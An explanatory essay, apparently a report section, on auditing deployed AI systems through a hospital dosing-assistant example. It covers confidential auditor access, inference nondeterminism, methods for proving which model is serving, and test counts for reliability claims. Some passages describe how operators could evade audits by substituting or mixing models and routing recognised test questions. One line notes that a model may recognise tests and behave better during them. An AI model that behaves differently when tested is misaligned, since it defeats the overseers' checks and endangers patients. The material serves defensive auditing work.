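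The forecast for AAL-2 therefore looks slightly optimistic. METR's autumn work at Anthropic matches that level in length and in much of its access, but it was mainly about the speed of research. A full AAL-2 audit would also repeat some of the company's safety tests and check that the examined model was the one in use. AAL-3 by early 2027 looks much less likely, because its auditors need the authority to examine whatever worries them. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff to act as a real check.

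### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards, and details of training methods could help a competitor, especially if the same auditor works for both companies. Privacy law and export controls also restrict what a company may show and to whom.

An auditor with access to a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and in May probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Keeping auditors out wouldn't make companies' secrets safe, though. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier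 companies have already had research stolen.

The simplest precaution is to have the auditors work in the developer's offices, on its computers, so that no files leave the building. Companies planning a merger often go further and use "clean teams", small groups who may see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where knowing them would give an unfair advantage. A developer could similarly show its training methods to two vetted auditors and let the rest of the team see only their conclusions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most sensitive material from most of its own staff.

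When auditors work on-site, the developer may be able to watch the tests and train its next model to pass them. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read, could protect both sides. The developer loads the weights, the auditor loads the test questions, and only the agreed results come out. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues say the technique needs to become much more efficient before it can work for frontier models.

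These methods protect secrets from the auditor, or from thieves who target the auditor, but the public still has to decide whether to believe the report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but redacted nothing. A report with no redactions may come from an auditor who saw less.

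Some of the newer agreements limit redaction. Under Apollo Research's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. Transluce will give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw the unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may when a client withholds its records.

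For the hospital assistant, the most sensitive material may be the patients' details in the request logs. An auditor needs real requests to build a realistic test. Removing names may not be enough to protect patients, because the right dose can depend on age, weight, kidney function and other medicines, and together these could identify a patient on a small ward. The auditor would probably have to read the logs inside the hospital and invent patients with similar problems for the test.

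## Identifying the model that ran, and re-running it exactly

The hospital's certificate would name four configurations. An auditor who returns three months later needs to know whether one of those four is still answering the nurses. The auditor can resend an old question and compare the two answers, but they may differ even if nobody has changed the weights, the software or the chips and the operator has switched off random sampling.

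### Why the same question gets different answers

Computers keep only a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer keeps only about 16 digits and loses the 0.1 in the first step. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In a less extreme test, Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

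A language model adds up thousands of products to get each of its internal numbers. The chip divides these sums among many small processors and then combines the parts. Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got identical results every time. This is evidence against a popular explanation for why a model's answers to the same prompt vary, which was that the processors finish in an unpredictable order.

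The company traced the problem to batch size. Serving software processes several users' requests together to save time, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the chip divides its sums. In a large batch, each processor might handle whole sums by itself. In a small one, some processors would be idle, so the software may split a single sum across several processors, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Users can't see or control the batch size, because it depends on how many other people are using the server.

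Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights, always taking the top-scoring token. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The company then replaced the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

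The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after it was improved. The matrix multiplications alone lost about 20% of their speed. These were early, lightly optimised kernels. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has since reported very little slowdown from the batch-invariant kernels it wrote for its V4 models.

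For most questions to the hospital assistant, the rounding would at most change the wording. But if "5 mg" and "50 mg" scored almost equally for some unusual question, the server's load could determine which dose the nurse sees. An auditor who runs the test questions overnight on a quiet server is also testing different arithmetic from what the ward gets under the server's load at nine in the morning. The developer should either use batch-invariant kernels or let the auditor test at realistic batch sizes.

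### What has to stay fixed

An operator can also leave the standard kernels in place and record the batch size. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this with two widely used, unmodified serving programs. Repeated runs gave bit-identical results if five things stayed the same: the chip model, the software versions, the number format and the kernels that handle it, how the model was split across chips, and the batch size. The text of the other requests in the batch never affected the results.

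Two separate A100 chips gave identical results, so small manufacturing differences don't matter. The H100 and H200, which share a design generation, also matched each other, but neither matched the A100. One minor software update changed nothing, while a larger one shifted the model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

Cankaya found one exception. Certain kernels that unpack quantised weights do use atomic operations, which people had wrongly blamed for the whole problem. These operations let processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The same quantised model gave repeatable results with one kernel and varying results with another. The hospital's developer should therefore check which kernel its quantised version uses before the auditor starts work.

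An auditor may not own the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step of four Nvidia chips (the A100, H100, L40 and L40S). To copy the chips' built-in approximations of exponentials, Cankaya ran one instruction on every possible 32-bit input and stored the results in a 4-gigabyte table. In one test on a small model, the program correctly predicted all of the roughly 71 million intermediate values.

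The emulator wouldn't make the hospital's two chip families agree with each other. It would let an auditor with neither chip work out what each of them should have produced. It also has several limits:

- Cankaya tested it on a model with 4 billion weights. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most frontier models, although several such models did give repeatable results on real chips.
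- It covers only Nvidia chips.
- On the H100, Nvidia's software sometimes uses secret kernels for texts shorter than about 250 tokens. In one test with 100 tokens, 38% of the values from one step were wrong.
- It covers running a model but not training one, where atomic operations are more common.

### What the developer has to log

Nobody can re-run an answer months later unless the operator kept the right records. Cankaya's list has five items:

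1. the chip model;
2. the exact weights, in the number format that was in use;
3. how the operator split the model across chips, recorded separately for reading the question and for writing the answer;
4. the versions of the numerical software, including any custom kernels;
5. the batch size at every step, which adds only one whole number per step.

If the software reads some requests and writes answers to others in the same step, the log must also include their lengths. If the operator uses batch-invariant kernels, the log can omit the batch size.

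These items only let an auditor reproduce the rounding. To reproduce a complete answer from the hospital assistant, the auditor would also need the sampling settings, the random seed (the number that determines the "random" draws) and the full text the model received, including the harness's instructions and the drug database's results. The auditor would need the original results because the database's entries may have changed since that day.

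The operator can store a hash of one set of values from late in the calculation instead of keeping all the intermediate numbers. A hash is a short string computed from data so that changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different string. The late values depend on nearly everything before them, so a matching hash is strong evidence that the whole calculation was the same.

### Five ways to show which model is running

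An operator that charges for the full version of a model can save money by running a smaller or quantised one instead. Operators can also run the wrong model by mistake, and such mistakes are common enough to worry about, as Anthropic's 2025 serving faults showed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving the Kimi K2 model in which some matched the reference version's use of tools only 61% to 72% of the time.

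| Method | Whom the auditor has to trust | Cost and scale today | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Whoever computes the hash on the live server | Minutes, for a model of any size | The server may be running a different file |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access to the server | About 3% less output from one busy chip | Extracted keys; models too big for the protected memory |
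| Recomputing a sample | Whoever keeps the log | A small fraction of the original computing | Requests missing from the log; mismatches with no clear cause |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody, if the mathematics and proof software are sound | Up to 15 minutes per token at 13 billion weights | Too slow; covers a slightly different calculation |
| Statistical test on answers | Whoever supplies the reference copy | Often under $1 per test | Misses light quantisation and occasional substitution |

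A file hash is the simplest check. The auditor records the hash of the tested weights, and someone later compares it with the hash of the weights on the hospital's server. The current model and its quantised version need separate hashes, as do the harness and the serving software. This catches honest mistakes, such as an engineer loading last month's version. But a dishonest operator could keep the certified file on the server for inspectors and use a cheaper model to answer the nurses.

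### Letting the chip vouch for the model

Hardware attestation lets an auditor check which model file the computation used. The operator runs the model inside a secure enclave, where the hardware hashes the software and weights as they load and signs the hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records, then compares the hashes with those of the tested configuration.

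Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how much total output a server with one H100 lost when it ran a model with 8 billion weights inside an enclave. The loss was about 3% with 64 requests at a time and 15% with only one. They consider attestation the most robust defence against software tricks, but operators have to agree to offer it. The serving software also needs to be open to inspection, since an outsider can't learn what a secret program does from a signed hash of it.

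Attestation requires the auditor to trust the chip maker instead of the operator. That is probably acceptable for a hospital in an ordinary commercial dispute, but would be much less so between rival governments. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper about arms-control-style agreements, Cankaya doubts that either side would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments or the vendors' own.

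The operator also has physical access to the server. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with that access extracts signing keys from Intel and AMD enclaves using less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker can then use the stolen keys to make an unprotected Nvidia chip look protected. An auditor who relies on attestation therefore needs some assurance about who can physically access the servers.

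Size is another obstacle, because the largest models don't fit in the protected memory of a single enclave, as Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. In their design, the operator runs the model on ordinary chips, saves the intermediate results at several points between its layers, and sends the client hashes of them. The client later picks a block of layers at random, and an enclave recalculates only that block. The weights stay with the operator, so the design could suit a hospital whose developer rents a secret model from another company. The enclave accepts small rounding differences, so the check isn't bit-for-bit.

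### Recomputing a random sample

If the auditor can hold a copy of the weights, recomputation is more direct. The operator logs every request and immediately gives the auditor hashes of the records, so it can't alter the records later. The auditor then chooses requests at random, asks for their full records and runs the requests again.

A small sample is enough to catch frequent cheating. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and the auditor checks *k* of them, the chance of picking at least one false record is

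*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose the operator secretly sends 1% of the hospital's questions to a cheaper model. An auditor who recomputes 300 randomly chosen requests has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those. 300 would also be enough for a service with a million times as many requests, because the chance depends on the fraction diverted and the number checked, not on the total. If the operator diverts only one request in 1,000, the auditor needs to recompute about 3,000 for the same chance.

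If the records contain hashes of internal values, they will reveal a substitute model even when its answer is identical to the real model's. An operator could forge the hashes by also running the real model, but that would take as much computation as serving it honestly. Cankaya estimates that the basic arithmetic for re-running 3,200 sampled requests to a large model would keep about three server processors busy for a day, and that emulating the chips' rounding would multiply this by at least ten.

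In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their own company's commercial version of exact recomputation. The operator signs a receipt containing the model's identity, the chip type, and hashes of the request and answer. Anyone can challenge the result for a limited time. If someone does, a committee re-runs the request inside enclaves, and the operator loses a deposit if the answers don't match byte for byte. The scheme requires everyone to use the same type of chip for a given request. It also assumes that committee members holding at least two-thirds of the money at stake are honest.

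Where exact matching isn't practical, an auditor can allow for rounding differences. Karvonen and colleagues have the operator and auditor use the same random seed. The auditor runs the operator's answer through a trusted copy of the model to find which token the seed should have selected at each point. In their tests, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. When a token doesn't match, the auditor measures how far its score fell below the expected token's. The gap is usually small if rounding caused the mismatch, and larger if the operator ran a different model.

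This method detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from 300 tokens, perhaps two or three of the assistant's answers. Detecting a milder change, which compressed only the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With a mixture of chip types, the standard version struggled to detect the smallest changes on one model, such as a slight increase in randomness. Allowing for more legitimate variation makes it easier for a careful cheat to go undetected.

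All forms of recomputation depend on a complete log, because an auditor can't sample a request that the operator never recorded. The hospital could help by keeping its own count of the questions it sent. According to Cankaya's working paper, a mismatch could be caused by cheating, a fault in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. The hospital and the developer should therefore agree beforehand how to investigate a mismatch and when one should suspend the certificate.

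### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid most of these problems. The operator publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which works like a hash. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produced that answer from that question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the operator or the chip maker.

The difficulty is that these proofs are slow to generate. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that the fastest existing system takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues put the proof time more exactly at 803 seconds. Each pass normally produces one token, so a 100-token answer about paracetamol would take about 22 hours to prove.

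Existing systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chip runs. The proofs need exact arithmetic, so the operator first has to convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which round differently. For the hospital assistant, I would treat the converted model as another configuration, since nobody would have shown that it makes dangerous errors at the same rate as the original. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system that would check the chip's actual arithmetic, and they think a working prototype is about three years away. They designed it to check training runs, not the answers of a model in use.

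### Testing with nothing but the answers

The hospital probably has no access to the logs or the chips, but it can compare the assistant's answers with those of a trusted copy if the developer lets an auditor hold one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing*.

The auditor chooses 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from the trusted copy and ten from the live service, with random sampling switched on. For any two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token. The test score is

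*D* = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

where *A* is the average count for two answers from the trusted copy, *B* is the average for two answers from the service, and *C* is the average for one answer from each. If both are running the same model, the three averages should be about equal and *D* should be close to zero. Suppose *A* is 12, *B* is 13 and *C* is 11. Then *D* is 12 + 13 − 22, or 3.

To check whether a score of 3 is unusually high, the auditor compares the trusted copy with itself 1,000 times. Any difference in those runs is due to chance. If only 5% of them score above 2, for example, the auditor sets the limit at 2 and flags the service for exceeding it. A service running the same model as the trusted copy would then have a 5% chance of being flagged by mistake.

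In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against changes such as 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per test. It flagged 11 of them, when chance alone would explain only one or two.

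But a flagged service isn't necessarily worse or dishonest. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that a test like Gao's flagged one service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the rate fell to 21%. Their own test, which ranks each answer by how typical it is of the trusted copy, tolerated the missing space and rarely flagged the same model for running on another type of chip. But it rarely detected 8-bit quantisation in two of the three models they tried.

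An operator can also easily hide a substitute model by mixing its answers with genuine ones. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version, Gao's test did no better than chance. An operator who recognises the auditor's questions can send those to the real model. This is harder when the questions look ordinary and each is asked only once.

The most realistic trial so far, in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), allows for differences between honest operators, such as sampling settings or default instructions. The paper adapted the two older tests to tolerate these differences, but with 200 requests, neither could then detect a service that sent 10% of them to another model. The paper's own method first adjusts for anything that makes all the answers slightly more or less likely under the trusted copy, then counts the individual answers that still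 look unusual. It caught the 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and wrongly flagged each of the 26 ordinary honest services at most 7% of the time.

When the previous release of the same model was substituted on the developer's own platform, the method caught it at most 7% of the time on long answers. Heavily quantised versions also passed when the answers were short. These failures would matter to the hospital because they involve the substitutions an assistant's developer is most likely to make, whether to save money or because an update failed on some servers.

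A hospital without a trusted copy of the model can at least check whether the service has changed since last week. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the most likely output. A small change to the model is enough to make one token more likely than the other, so regular checks need only a few of these prompts and cost about one-thirtieth as much as earlier methods. If a check detected a change, the hospital could ask the developer for the logs.

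None of these tests can confirm that the rate of dangerous doses has stayed the same, because a few hundred answers are too few to reveal errors that rare.

For the hospital, the best combination today is probably a hash for each certified model, a complete log, and a few hundred recomputed requests each month. The change-detection test could run daily in between. Attestation would also help on chips that support it, particularly if the developer refuses to let the auditor hold the weights.

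### When the wrong answer reproduces perfectly

None of these identity checks would stop the certified model from giving an overdose, because an exact rerun reproduces wrong doses as well as correct ones. The checks are more useful after an accident, when an investigator with a full log can reproduce the answer and establish that the certified model wrote it. The investigator can then change one thing at a time, such as the batch size, the number format or the database entry, to find out what led the model to give the overdose.

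Exact reproducibility also affects how an auditor should count tests. If the developer fixes the random seed and uses batch-invariant kernels, the model will give the same answer every time it gets the same question. Asking one question 10,000 times then reveals no more about whether the model gives dangerous answers than asking it once, so the auditor needs a different question for each test.

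## How many tests a reliability claim needs

To support the hospital's claim, an auditor needs the assistant to answer 29,956 different questions without recommending a dangerous dose. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous doses is below 1 in 10,000. The same calculation works for any system, as long as the outcome of one test doesn't affect the others.

### The zero-failure rule

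Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is *p*. It gets through one test with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants an assistant at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of getting through, so

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the auditor needs about 3/*p* tests for 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the hospital's claim would need about 46,000 tests.

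The auditor can also plan a longer test that allows one failure, which needs about 47,400 tests to give the same 95% confidence. But the auditor has to choose the plan before starting. Extending the shorter test to 47,400 whenever it produces one failure gives the assistant a second chance, and raises the probability that an assistant at the limit passes from 5% to about 7.6%.

Systems that meet the limit often fail these tests too. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, would pass the zero-failure test only 22% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it would pass 74% of the time, or 92% if the auditor used the longer test. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of getting a certificate therefore needs an assistant with a failure rate about one tenth of the claimed limit.

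*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the rule to a language-model system that turns plain English into a formal engineering notation. All 604 test cases ended without errors, which supports a failure rate below about 0.5%. The paper restricts this conclusion to the mix of prompts and models it tested.

The hospital's certificate covers four configurations, and each has to meet the bound by itself, so the auditor needs nearly 120,000 answers. Having two pharmacists spend a minute each on every answer would be expensive but possible, taking about 4,000 hours of their combined time.

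### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. Showing this by the same rule would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the classic case against trying to demonstrate very high reliability by testing. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

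They also examined two shortcuts. One is to track how the failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs, and extrapolate the trend. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But each remaining bug shows up more rarely than the one before, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

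The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. But separate teams tend to make similar mistakes. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Testers also can't simply measure how often reliable versions fail together, because versions that do so once in 10 million hours would probably get through a century of testing without a joint failure.

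Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a perfect record should lead someone to expect. If software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, they put its chance of surviving another *t* hours at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. Evidence of a good development process doesn't add enough to close this gap. If a company's method has succeeded on all ten of its projects, a similar calculation gives the next project a 92% chance of success, which is far too low to support a claim that the chance of failure is one in a billion.

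Software this reliable may still exist. Some has built up an excellent record in service, but nobody could have proved beforehand that it would.

Aviation's software guideline calls for evidence of careful development instead of a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini thought this evidence fell far short of the assurance needed. British nuclear guidance at the time didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from something other than the software.

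The original target for Sizewell B's computerised protection system was one failure in 10,000 demands, but the tests done for licensing didn't represent real demands. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000), experts agreed that the evidence supported only one failure in 1,000 demands, and engineers who re-examined the safety of the whole plant found that this was enough. After licensing, engineers ran a statistical test large enough to check the original target.

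Littlewood also explains why a simple backup helps so much. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and the backup has a 1% chance of containing any fault at all. If the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup has a fault, the chance that both systems fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. This independence is easier to believe than independence between the failures of two complicated programs, because it concerns only whether the backup has a fault, while two complicated programs may fail on the same difficult inputs.

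### Using what the auditor already believes

An auditor may have good reasons to trust a system before testing it. Bayesian statistics can include those reasons in a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. The test results then update these probabilities. But few people can justify a complete prior, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's details.

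Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor might say only "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than *ε*", where *ε* is the developer's engineering goal. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence after the tests. If there are no failures, the worst prior allows just two possibilities: the rate is exactly *ε*, with probability *θ* (here 0.9), or it is just above the limit *p*. The confidence after *n* tests is then

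*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. The zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that a car is at least that safe. The table gives their results for an assessor who starts with some confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The last column applies the same formula to the hospital assistant, with an engineering goal of 1 in a million.

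| Confidence in the goal before testing | Miles without a death | Hospital tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | about 7,500 |
| 10% | 476 million | about 51,900 |
| Zero-failure rule, no prior | 275 million | 29,956 |

The method requires much more evidence once failures occur. After 43 deaths, showing that the car is 20% safer than human drivers would take 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion by the classical method. This form of prior also can't support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however long a car runs without a death. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) has since extended the approach to predict how likely software is to keep running without failure.

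The obvious objection is that the number of tests depends mostly on the prior. Starting with 90% confidence instead of 10% means the hospital needs over 44,000 fewer tests, which gives the developer a reason to claim the higher figure. Littlewood and Strigini insisted that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation, and complained that software engineers had often made strong claims for their methods with little evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems turned out to be safe after similar checks. They also point out that a car can have a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means.

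Nobody has a comparable record for hospital assistants built on language models. Until someone does, an auditor should probably treat 90% as too optimistic and also report the result without the prior.

### When tests resemble each other

The rule assumes the tests are independent. If the auditor writes 3,000 questions and rewords each one ten times, the 30,000 results may contain little more information than 3,000 would. In the worst case, where all ten versions of a question always pass or fail together, a perfect score only supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

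The auditor may also be unsure how strongly the test results are correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds this doubt to conservative Bayesian inference. In its example, an assessor starts out 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. Every success adds confidence if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, but if the assessor allows some chance that successes come in clusters, confidence rises at first and then falls as failure-free tests accumulate.

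A very long run of successes might mean that the questions are too easy or that the grader is missing failures, so an assessor can be more confident after seeing some failures than after seeing none. For the hospital, the auditor could mix known dangerous answers into the ones the pharmacists judge, to check that they would notice a failure.

If the software might have no faults at all, confidence levels off instead of falling. By Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor who starts 70% confident that the software is perfect, and 10% confident that the tests are positively linked, can never get above about 87.5%. This exception doesn't apply to language models, because nobody expects them to be perfect.

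### Asking what nurses really ask

A system's failure rate depends on what people ask it to do as well as on the software. Reliability engineers call the mix of requests in real use the operational profile. A test supports a claim about real use only if it samples requests in the same proportions or corrects for the difference.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing for reliability from testing to find faults, where testers choose hard cases. The number of faults they find is a poor guide to how often users will meet one. In a study of nine IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

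Testers can still concentrate on hard cases if they weight the results by how common each kind of case is in real use. Suppose the auditor asks 15,000 questions about patients with failing kidneys, who account for 2% of real requests, and 15,000 about everyone else. The assistant gives three dangerous answers, all about kidney patients. The raw rate is 1 in 10,000. The rate for kidney patients is 1 in 5,000, but they account for only 2% of requests, so the estimated rate in real use is 1 in 250,000. The auditor still couldn't certify the assistant, because 15,000 tests without a dangerous answer on the other 98% of requests aren't enough to rule out an overall rate of nearly 1 in 5,000.

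*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds such profiles into a Bayesian method that also predicts the chance of completing several future tasks in a row. The paper tests the method on four models, using two sets of programming tasks and two of reading questions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, succeeded on 47% and 42% of the programming tasks, and on 91% and 55% of the reading questions, so people using it for different tasks could see very different success rates. At 91% per task, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 39%.

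The paper used test set sizes as a stand-in for real usage. It also assumed that every task starts in a fresh session, so the method wouldn't suit an agent that remembers earlier tasks.

### Asking the same question again

Because of random sampling, an auditor can learn more by repeating a question. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 90 safety-related prompts, using the setting that is supposed to turn the randomness off. With three tries per prompt, the models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. With 100 tries per prompt, every model had fewer prompts on which it never failed than with three.

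The result also depended on what counted as a failure. The table covers two of the models, with 9,000 answers from each.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful answers and failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| All of these, plus gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma looks about four times worse than GPT-OSS by the first definition, eleven times worse by the second, and two and a half times worse by the third.

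Under any of these definitions, 9,000 answers to 90 prompts are not 9,000 independent tests of what users might ask. Repeating prompts measures how often the model fails on them, but only new prompts can reveal failures nobody has thought of. For the hospital's claim, the auditor should spend most of the budget on new questions and repeat the ones where the assistant came close to a dangerous answer.

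### Graders that make mistakes

Pharmacists would need 4,000 hours to grade the answers, so the auditor will want to use another language model instead. Suppose this grader misses 10% of dangerous doses. An assistant that fails at the limit of 10 times in 100,000 would then appear to fail only 9 times. If the grader finds nothing wrong in 29,956 answers, the auditor can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 9,000. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs 33,285 tests, or 11% more.

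*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a general correction. In terms of failures, it is

true rate = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

where *m* is the share of all answers that the grader flags, *s* is the share of dangerous answers it flags, and *f* is the share of acceptable answers it flags by mistake.

When failures are rare, a small error in *f*, the rate at which the grader wrongly flags acceptable answers, can badly distort the estimate. If *f* is 1%, the auditor gets about 300 false alarms in 30,000 answers, while an assistant at the limit would give only three dangerous answers. Misjudging *f* by 0.01 percentage points would shift the estimate by as much as the entire limit. It's much better to have pharmacists read the 300 flagged answers, which takes them about ten hours, than to correct the estimate using *f*.

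Missed failures are harder to deal with because the auditor doesn't know where they are. If the grader misses 10 out of 100 known dangerous answers, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 16%, and the auditor would need about 35,800 tests to allow for that. The known dangerous answers may also be easier to catch than the assistant's own mistakes. A grader built on the same model as the assistant might confuse the same two drug names and miss every overdose that results.

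Statistical methods can't make up for a bad grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) includes a case study on biology questions in which diagnostic checks could reveal that a comparison between models was unreliable but couldn't fully correct it.

### People who are trying to make it fail

All these calculations assume that failures occur by chance, but an attacker looks for a request that works and reuses it. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) analysed repeated answers to JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests. It found a 90% probability that, for at least one request, the tested model responded safely less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found that request would succeed on almost every attempt, however safe the model was on average.

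A failure rate measured on nurses' ordinary questions is therefore very weak evidence about deliberate misuse, which needs a separate security assessment. The measured rate could also be too low if the model recognises tests and behaves better during them.

### What testing alone can support

The table applies the zero-failure rule to one configuration of the hospital assistant, with two pharmacists spending a minute each on every answer.

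| Claim, at 95% confidence | Tests without a failure | Pharmacists' time | Can testing alone support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours | Yes |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours | Yes |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours | Yes, at a high cost |
| Fewer than 1 in a million | about 3 million | 100,000 hours | Only with an extremely good automated grader |
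| At least a 95% chance of a year without a dangerous dose | about 43 million | 1.4 million hours | Not realistically |

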